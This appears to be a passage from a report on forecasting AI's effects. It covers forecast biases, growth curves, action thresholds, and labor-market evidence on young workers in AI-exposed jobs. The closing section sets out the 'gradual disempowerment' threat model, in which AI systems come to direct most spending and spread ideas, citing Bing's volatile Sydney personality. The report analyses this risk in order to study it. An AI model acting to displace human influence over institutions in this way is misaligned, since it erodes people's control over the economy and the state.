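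The second mistake is an almost pure case of exponential growth bias. The first resembles the interest-rate forecasters' expectation of a return to normal, and it was a reasonable hedge when Todd made it. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

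This record of missed forecasts is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems. Measures of AI progress tend to rise together, so one unexpected acceleration could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored a fixed set of 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology. A forecaster who responded to the AI results by expecting all change to come sooner would have done worse on the climate questions.

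### When the curve is about to flatten

Extending a growth curve can also go badly wrong. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, a half-joking article in Science in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. Because growth had been speeding up, the formula gave an infinite population on the date in the title. The real population was slightly ahead of the formula for the next three decades, but its growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. For 2020 the formula gave about 27 billion people, but there were fewer than 8 billion.

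A common model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as a quantity approaches a ceiling, K:

growth per year = r × x × (1 − x/K)

While x is small compared with K, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow by about 40% a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
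|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 23 | 28 | 29 |
| 15 | 61 | 135 | 156 |
| 20 | 89 | 456 | 837 |
| 25 | 98 | 818 | 4,500 |

After five years, the three differ by about 4%, which ordinary noise could hide. After 25 years, the largest is 46 times the smallest. To choose among them with only the first five years of data, a forecaster has to know something about the limit, such as how many children people want or how much electricity a grid can absorb at noon, because fitting curves more carefully can't settle the choice.

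Sometimes a curve flattens because the measure has a maximum. A FrontierMath score cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten, but the models may keep improving on problems outside the test. An analyst who mistook that flattening for a real slowdown would make the opposite error from von Foerster's.

Assuming an early ceiling is also risky, as the record on solar power shows. It is better to give each curve a probability and find the first date when they would clearly differ. Here that is around year 10, when the lowest curve is a fifth below the other two.

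### Pairing distant questions with near ones

A near-term marker is a question that will be answered soon and whose answer should change the long-range forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute uses such markers in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round, from April and May 2026. Participants were asked about AI's effect on society by 2040 and about the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

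The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and all three groups gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A reader in May 2026 therefore had some reason to think the panel was still underestimating the pace of AI, without waiting until 2040.

How much weight to give such a marker is uncertain. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the nuclear experts were more accurate than others at both 5 and 25 years, while the border experts had no advantage at either. This suggests that early accuracy carries over to longer forecasts, but the evidence covers only two subjects. A marker can also measure the wrong thing. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because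 they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect different rates of progress. A task-length record will not settle that disagreement, so the experts would also need a marker of economic effects.

AI may make it easier to ask many such questions. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers don't yet know how well they do on other kinds.

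### Asking for levels and comparing them with simple rules

Yes-or-no questions about events hide how far off a forecast was. The expert panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI did so in 2026. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, but spreading the 60% evenly over the 15 years to 2040 gives only about a 4% chance for any one year. A large error is obvious when the forecast is of a level, such as a predicted test score of 32% when the result was 94%.

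Forecasting a level also makes it possible to compare the forecast with the existing trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts forecast how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. Those losses had grown by 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. If the recent growth continued, the figure would be about $87 billion, so the experts expected growth to slow even with rapid AI progress. Without this comparison, a reader would probably take $70 billion for an alarming forecast of accelerating crime. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, since three years is a short trend and banks may improve their defenses, but they may also have underestimated compounding.

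A forecast of a level also needs a fixed baseline, or its meaning will change before it can be checked. The panel asked when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals, as they performed in 2025, at nearly all non-physical tasks. If it had compared AI with the professionals of each future year, people who used AI at work would have kept raising the standard AI had to beat. The experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and their median date, if that happens, was 2050. The case for fixing the year rests on this kind of reasoning, since no study here compared the accuracy of forecasts with fixed and moving baselines.

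The evidence for simple benchmarks is better. A forecast of no change beat the official projection of interest rates but did badly on nuclear weapons over 25 years, and we could not have seen either result without making the comparison. It makes sense to publish two benchmarks, one that assumes no change and one that extends the trend, and to ask forecasters to explain why their forecasts differ from these.

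### Asking the same people again

Repeating a survey can show whether experts' beliefs are drifting. Participants in the expert panel forecast AI's effect on society in summer 2025 and again nine months later, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the average expert forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's forecast hardly changed. Comparing the same people avoids a composition effect, in which the average rises only because more optimistic people have joined.

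If a panel revises its estimate upward time after time, the current estimate is probably still too low. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so a panel with good judgment should revise upward about as often as downward. One upward revision isn't a pattern, but other results also suggest underestimation. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth round, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that experts substantially underestimated progress on one benchmark. They forecast a score of 14% for 2026, and a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

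Averaging different people's forecasts also helps. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, the average forecast beat most of the individuals who contributed to it, and the gain was largest for 25-year forecasts. Averaging cancels random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as expecting interest rates to return to their former level.

In the panel's ninth round, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035. A constant risk of about 4% a year would give roughly 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050, so their answers were fairly consistent, at least in the aggregate. This is another example of the horizon problem, because a forecaster who shared the experts' view would say "no" to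 the same question about any single year.

The same round asked about democratic backsliding. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected about two of today's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as now. If AI progresses rapidly, the experts gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian. The tenth round asked about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts that, if progress is rapid, there will be over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and life expectancy will rise by ten years.

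A panel's forecasts can also be misreported. An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asked what percentage of panelists would eventually describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported the answers as the probability of each. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have appeared to give rapid progress a 20% chance. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

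### Deciding in advance when to act

A good forecast is useless if nobody acts on it, so it can be paired with a threshold, which is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due. The argument for fixing the threshold early is that people choose it before they have grown used to the change or know whom the response will hurt.

The threshold for acting depends on the costs. A response that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. Moving an archive out of a flood plain for $1 million to protect records worth $10 million is worthwhile if a flood is more than 10% likely. If the risk is 1% each year, someone who considers only the coming year will never move it. Over 25 years the risk is 22%, which justifies the move, leaving aside interest. The longer period is appropriate because the archive has to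 move only once. For a cost that recurs every year, such as insurance, the yearly risk is the right one to use.

There is little direct evidence that preset thresholds work better than case-by-case judgment. One encouraging case is in Bangladesh, where aid agencies agreed in advance to send cash to poor households when flood forecasts passed certain levels. The forecasts passed those levels in July 2020, and the payments went out before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than similar households that did not. But the study compares early cash with no cash, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preset rule. Floods also arrive within days, so the case doesn't test whether preset thresholds help when change is slow enough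 for people to get used to it.

Thresholds can fail in at least three ways. One is that the people in charge set them aside, as NASA did when it kept accepting O-ring damage that the shuttle's design did not allow. A threshold is therefore more credible if someone outside the program has to approve any exception and publish the reason. This also matters for AI companies, which now write thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic, for example, has one for research sped up by AI.

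Another weakness is a moving baseline, which can hide slow change. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically once unemployment, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The rule is a good signal of recessions, though it appears to have given a false alarm in 2024. Because its baseline covers only the previous year, unemployment could climb by 0.4 points a year for ten years, from 4% to 8%, without triggering it. Sahm designed the rule for sudden downturns. Detecting slow ones too would require a second threshold, measured from a fixed year.

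Finally, an event may fall outside a threshold's wording but still be the kind of change the threshold was meant to detect. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released them. A strict definition lets everyone agree on whether the threshold has been crossed, but somebody should also be responsible for reporting near misses and asking whether they call for the same response.

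## AI and work: what current indicators show and miss

A threshold works only if its indicator changes when the problem does. The obvious indicator for AI and jobs is the unemployment rate, which was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). That is low by historical standards. In October, the economist Guy Berger wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)* (2026) that the American labor market looked stronger than it had two or three months earlier.

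Unemployment can stay calm while work changes a great deal, because of how statisticians define it. They count people as unemployed only if they have no job and have recently looked for one:

unemployment rate = unemployed / (employed + unemployed)

A company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off. Some of the graduates it would have hired find other jobs, so they count as employed. Others stay in school or stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate leaves them out. Only those who keep looking without success raise the rate.

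*The Deflation Machine, Report No. 4*, by the blogger visiblefist, gives an example from official figures for mid-2026. Unemployment fell to 4.1%, but the share of adults who had a job or were looking for one also fell, from 62.1% in January to 61.4%. The share with a job was 58.9%. If the people who left the labor force had kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been (62.1 − 58.9) / 62.1, or a little over 5%. Some of them had surely retired or gone back to school, so this figure overstates hidden unemployment.

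Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked whether unemployment figures missed a problem among recent graduates by leaving out people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. They used the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including the people who were not looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

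The young people who missed out may have taken worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, describes such graduates working in retail and food service. Unemployment figures count a computer science graduate as employed whether they serve coffee or write software.

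The two findings are compatible. If a fifth of graduates have the most exposed majors and their employment rate falls by 5 percentage points, the rate for all graduates falls by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss.

### The missing office jobs

Comparing employment with its earlier trend can reveal hiring that never happened. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 report that made this comparison, by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the gap came from workers who were never hired rather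 than from layoffs.

Earlier in 2026, Burning Glass's chief economist, Gad Levanon, estimated a gap twice that size in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. Employment in finance, information, and professional and business services grew by a steady 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019, and he extended that growth to early 2026. Actual employment was about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that projection. Levanon seems to have included more jobs than the November report did, but the gap also depends heavily on which years set the growth rate. His figures imply about 33.4 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 34.5 million in early 2026. The table shows how the gap changes if only the assumed growth rate changes.

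| Assumed growth per year | Expected jobs, early 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% | 36.6 million | 2.1 million |
| 1.2% | 35.9 million | 1.4 million |
| 0.5% | 34.4 million | None |

Levanon's five-year baseline includes only years of economic growth. A baseline that starts in 2005 includes the financial crisis, so its average growth is lower. Either baseline is reasonable, but if the labor force grows more slowly as the population ages, even the trend line from the 2005 baseline would be too steep.

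The baseline also affects how plausible the rival explanations are. The November report names higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom. Levanon rejects the second because employment in late 2022 had only just returned to his trend line, so companies had no surplus staff to shed. But he uses the steep trend line. With trend growth of 1.2% a year, employment in late 2022 was already about 700,000 above trend, and the later fall is roughly what a correction would produce.

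Levanon's better argument is that the gap kept widening and reached about 8% in all three sectors, including banking and insurance, which did not have the technology industry's hiring boom. Output in these sectors also kept growing. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), they added 569,000 jobs a year in the 2010s, but their employment has fallen 1.9% since November 2022. Companies were producing more with fewer people, which is consistent with AI but also with companies making better use of their staff after hiring too many.

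RAISE US is not a neutral party. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. But Levanon's job counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and anyone can redo the calculation with other years.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

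Comparing groups of workers avoids having to guess what total employment should have been. The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of Americans. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and follow workers of different ages.

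Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The shortfall had been 15% eleven months earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

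The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not an absolute fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Relative to the others, employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended at 0.89/1.10, or 0.81, of its starting level. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations, much as manufacturing's share of jobs once fell because other employers were expanding.

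Several details suggest AI plays a part. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. The researchers also list reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

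Government records support the basic pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), another Census Bureau paper, used records that link employers and employees. In the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after the release of ChatGPT, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately after the release at the end of November 2022, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few companies could have reorganized their recruitment around ChatGPT within a few months.

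Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the pattern is new. They used the same government records to compare changes in young workers' employment in exposed and other industries, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. This removes the effect of anything that changed employment in exposed industries equally for both age groups. The table gives changes in employment from 2021–22 to the end of 2025 in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes. The figure for older workers in other industries can be calculated from the other figures.

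| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
| 35–44 | +2.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| Young minus older | | | −17.8 |

Meng and Chen then applied the same classification to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and got −16.8 and −19.3. Young people in these industries thus fell behind by about as much in two downturns that had nothing to do with generative AI. Perhaps employers that are nervous for any reason keep their trained staff and stop hiring beginners.

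In the earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers as well as younger ones. This time, older workers' employment in those industries seems to have held steady or grown slightly, and there has been no recession. The recent gap is also larger than in most periods without a downturn. But when the researchers shuffled the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector, a result this extreme came up about 12% of the time, so the gap could partly reflect other differences between industries.

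They also found that the split between less hiring and more departures depends on which workers are counted. Suppose a firm starts the quarter with 100 workers, hires 20, and loses 23, of whom 5 had arrived that same quarter. It has 20 hires and 23 departures if everyone is counted, but 15 and 18 if only people present at the start or end of the quarter are counted. Either way, it ends with 97 workers. A change in the number of very short jobs can therefore make hiring look stronger or weaker without affecting employment.

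### Why other studies find less

Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a study in March 2026 that measures jobs' exposure to AI by how people use the company's model, Claude. The usual, theoretical measure gives a task full weight if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require additional software. Massenkoff and McCrory count a feasible task only if enough people use Claude for it at work. They give it full weight when Claude does the task and half weight when Claude helps a person do it. If 30% of a job's hours go to tasks that Claude does and 40% to tasks it helps with, the job scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%.

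One study found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. There was tentative evidence that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations had fallen by about 14% since ChatGPT's release, with no similar fall for people over 25.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. It uses an index of how many workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of an earlier date:

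index = ½ × sum of |each occupation's share now − its share then|

In October 2025 the lab reported that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The index is poorly suited to detecting what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up about 3% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them moves the overall mix by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

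Economists at the European Central Bank studied companies instead of occupations and reported in March 2026 that euro-area firms making heavy use of AI were about 4% more likely than others to be taking on staff. This is reassuring about those firms but is weak evidence about total employment. Suppose a firm that adopts AI grows from 100 workers to 110 by winning customers from a rival that shrinks from 100 to 80. There are then ten fewer jobs overall, even though the adopter is hiring. Firms that were already growing may also be more willing to pay for new technology.

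| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed occupations, from payrolls | 19% shortfall |
| Meng and Chen, government records | Young and older Americans in exposed and other industries | 16% shortfall |
| Meng and Chen, household survey | Young and older Americans in exposed and other occupations | 12% shortfall, or about 2% with a different method |
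| Anthropic | Americans in more and less exposed occupations | No clear rise in unemployment, fewer young people starting jobs |
| Yale Budget Lab | The mix of occupations now and in the past | Slightly faster change than in earlier periods |
| European Central Bank | Euro-area firms that use AI heavily and other firms | Heavy users more likely to hire |

These results conflict less than the headlines about them do, because a problem confined to a small group can be large in the first two rows and nearly invisible in the fifth. Researchers do disagree about the firm-level evidence. As Meng and Chen note, one American study found that firms adopting AI slowed their junior hiring, a Danish study found no decline in early careers tied to adoption, and a third study linked a coding assistant to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

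There is fairly strong evidence that young workers have fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, but it is much less certain that AI caused most of the gap. IntuitionLabs reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using job postings, also found it difficult to attribute the slowdown in entry-level hiring to AI.

### How soon a trend in the gap becomes clear

The detection-time formula can roughly estimate how long it takes to confirm that the young workers' gap is widening. The gap rose from 15% to 19% in eleven months, a trend of about 4.4 points a year. Nobody has published the noise in a form the formula can use, so the noise levels and carry-over are assumptions. ADP's records cover millions of people, so their noise should be small, though slow to fade. A household survey reaches only a few thousand workers of this age each month.

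| Series | Trend per year | Monthly noise | Carry-over | Years to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in payroll records | 4.4 points | 1 point | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Gap in payroll records, noisier | 4.4 points | 2 points | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Gap in a household survey | 4.4 points | 5 points | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Same job losses, as a share of total employment | 0.13 points | 1 point | 0.95 | 29 |

Eleven months of data is too little to confirm the recent widening on its own. But the gap has widened by an average of 5.3 points a year since November 2022. By the formula, a trend that steep takes 1.5 to 2.4 years to detect in the payroll records, and the record is now more than three and a half years long. The trend is probably real, though the formula does not identify its cause.

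In the last row, the same losses are spread over the whole workforce, where booms and recessions cause much larger changes in employment. Someone who watched only total employment would need almost three decades to detect the losses. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a monthly update of the payroll figures by age and exposure, so someone could detect the losses sooner by tracking the group where the change is largest.

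### Eight indicators

| Indicator | What it registers | How early | What can mask a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | People without work who are looking for it | Late | People who take worse jobs, study or stop looking |
| Hiring | New starts | Within months | A general hiring slump, or a change in very short jobs |
| Entry-level postings | Employers' plans to recruit beginners | Before hiring changes | Rising requirements for the same job title |
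| Prime-age participation | Whether people aged 25 to 54 have or want work | Late | People under 25 are left out |
| Labor share | How output is split between workers and owners | Over many years | Recessions, revisions and the mix of industries |
| Wages | Pay of people who have jobs | Late | Fewer beginners, which raises the average |
| Task-level AI use | What people use AI for | Before any effect on jobs | Use of other companies' AI, or use that replaces nobody |
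| Course enrollment | What students expect of a career | Years before they graduate | Fees, visa rules and fashion |

Job postings give early warning, but different ways of counting them can show opposite trends. The November report found that in industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level jobs' share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021–22, which makes the drop look larger, and the year to June 2026 itself, which makes it look smaller.

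In apparent contrast, Coresignal, which sells job-market data, found that AI-exposed jobs rose from 11% to 12.5% of entry-level ads between early 2025 and early 2026, among employers that advertised in both years. But the share can rise even when the number of ads for exposed jobs falls. If employers post 100 entry-level ads one year, 11 of them for exposed jobs, and 80 the next, 10 of them for exposed jobs, the share rises from 11% to 12.5% although exposed ads have fallen by 9%. Analysts need the number of ads as well as the shares to tell whether ads for exposed jobs rose or fell.

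Prime-age participation is useful because it leaves out most retirees and students, so an aging population doesn't lower it. But it also leaves out everyone under 25, including most of the group Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about.

Average wages can rise because employers have stopped hiring beginners. A team of eight experienced people on $120,000 and two juniors on $60,000 earns $108,000 on average. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises by 11% without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, though their figures exclude bonuses and shares. The Census researchers detected the 13% fall in the earnings of exposed graduates because they followed people into whatever jobs they took, instead of tracking the pay for a given job.

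The labor share is the most direct measure of whether workers as a whole are losing ground. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It moves with the difference between two growth rates:

growth of the labor share ≈ growth of real hourly pay − growth of output per hour

If output per hour grows by 2.5% a year and real pay by 1.5%, a labor share of 54% falls by about half a point a year. A tool that lets companies produce more with the same staff will lower the share unless pay rises as fast as output.

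But most of the fall came before generative AI. The share had usually been around 60% or more until the early 2000s, and then it fell for reasons that economists still dispute, including trade, automation and the growth of very profitable firms. It also tends to rise early in a recession, when output falls faster than pay, so bad news for workers can look like a gain. A record low in 2025 is therefore a reason to watch the series, and weak evidence about AI. (The political effects of lost labor income are a separate question.)

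### Changes within jobs

Most of these indicators track people moving into, out of or between jobs, but AI may change the content of jobs more than their number. The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million Americans, around 7% of workers, may have to leave declining occupations in the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. They also estimate that over 70% of workers may spend more than 15% of their working time on new tasks. These projections depend on how quickly companies automate, but even the high estimate for people changing occupation is a small fraction of the number whose work would change within their current jobs.

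Let s be an occupation's share of all workers and a the share of its tasks that AI performs. The change in AI's share of all work is then approximately

sum of (s × change in a) + sum of (a × change in s)

AI's share of work can change within occupations or as workers move between them. If AI takes over a fifth of the tasks in every occupation and nobody changes jobs, AI's share of work rises by 20 percentage points while the Yale index stays at zero.

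Such a change may do no harm, since someone who spends less time on routine paperwork may prefer the job that remains, but it can also close off careers. *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC found that entry-level jobs still exist but have turned into jobs that young workers can't get, a change PwC calls "seniorization." A count of postings would not show this change if the job titles stayed the same.

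In testimony to the US Senate, Heck described a slower effect. Jobs such as bookkeeping and customer service let people without credentials learn enough to qualify for better-paid work. AI can reduce the number of these jobs, which is widely discussed, but it can also take over the tasks workers learned from, so that they keep the job but no longer become credible candidates for the next one. Heck thought this second effect might matter more. It would appear in the figures only years later, as a shortage of experienced people or as workers who never moved up.

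### Fast local changes inside a slow total

A national trend can be slow even when the people affected experience sudden change. Suppose there are 20 occupations with the same number of entry-level jobs, and each year a different one cuts those jobs by 40%. The national total falls by only 2% of its starting level each year, and after 20 years it is down by 40%.

Entry-level job postings in New York fell by about 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). Young people looking for work there could notice a drop that large without a statistical test. But 2022 was an unusually good year for hiring, and AI was much weaker then than now, so the drop is better evidence of how fast a local job market can change than of AI's effect on it.

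If AI spreads this way, creeping normality is mostly a problem for people outside the affected occupation, who see a national figure drifting as usual and assume that the occupation is a special case. Levanon describes a similar process inside companies, where a manager decides not to hire one quarter and does the same the next. The remedy is to watch many occupations and regions separately. That raises the number of false alarms, but a 40% drop in one occupation is so far outside normal fluctuations that the alarm threshold can be set high.

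Official labor statistics do not fully show AI's effects on work. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that these statistics can be poor at capturing jobs that emerge from new technologies. A task force convened by SCSP, a think tank focused on technology and national security, concluded in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) that the data needed to track AI's effects on workers in real time do not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality.

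### Requiring employers to report AI job cuts

Lawmakers have tried to get the missing information from employers. New York already required companies with at least 50 full-time workers in the state to give 90 days' notice of large layoffs. In March 2025 it began asking on the notice form whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the cuts. Companies that say yes must name the technology, such as AI. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had said yes.

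That result is hard to interpret. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but companies judge the cause themselves, and they can avoid bad publicity, at no risk, by not naming AI. Many layoffs also have several causes. When a company talks to investors, it can have the opposite incentive, because investors may prefer hearing that AI has made staff unnecessary to hearing that sales are weak.

The form's more basic limitation is that it covers only layoffs. If the main effect of AI is that companies hire fewer beginners, the form could miss it even if every company answered honestly.

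A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, comes closer to the problem. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had decided not to fill, because of AI. The department would publish the totals.

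Asking companies about unfilled positions makes sense, but the answers would be unreliable. A company can list the people it dismissed, but it can count positions it never opened only against a hiring plan, and each year's plan starts from the previous year's smaller staff. A company that cut its graduate intake from 100 to 60 could truthfully report 40 unfilled positions that year. If it planned for 60 graduates the next year and hired 60, it could truthfully report none.

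Employers could report how many people they hired and lost in each occupation, by age or experience, and which AI systems they introduced and when. These facts would be easier to check than causes. Meng and Chen conclude that researchers need such information, recorded before the hiring decision, to tell a hiring freeze from faster departures and to connect either one to AI. If each year's figures were compared with a fixed year, such as 2022, the missing 40 graduates would continue to show up.

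## AI and power: measuring a gradual loss of human influence

Workers who are hard to replace have some influence over their employers because they can strike or leave. Governments also have a reason to listen to people whose taxes and labor they need. If AI does more of the work, people could lose some of this influence as well as some of their pay, and labor statistics don't measure that influence.

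*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. The hypothesis doesn't require AI systems to rebel or to become much more capable overnight.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking, but also without trying, because every institution runs on human work and judgment. For example, a government that starved its people would soon run short of taxpayers and soldiers. The researchers think this unintentional influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

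Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and most of them get their money by working. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved on to others, but AI might be able to do those too. Money would then stop going mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and students who expect AI to take over an occupation may stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

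People could grow richer even as their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that apparent prosperity could hide it. In the hypothetical economy below, people direct 99% of spending at first and AI systems direct 1%. Human-directed spending grows by 3% a year and AI-directed spending by 40%.

| Year | Directed by people | Directed by AI | AI's share |
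|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 115 | 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 133 | 29 | 18% |
| 15 | 154 | 156 | 50% |
| 20 | 179 | 837 | 82% |

Spending directed by people never falls, so someone who watched only that column would see no sign of a problem for twenty years. Growth of 40% could level off long before then.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm,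 but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

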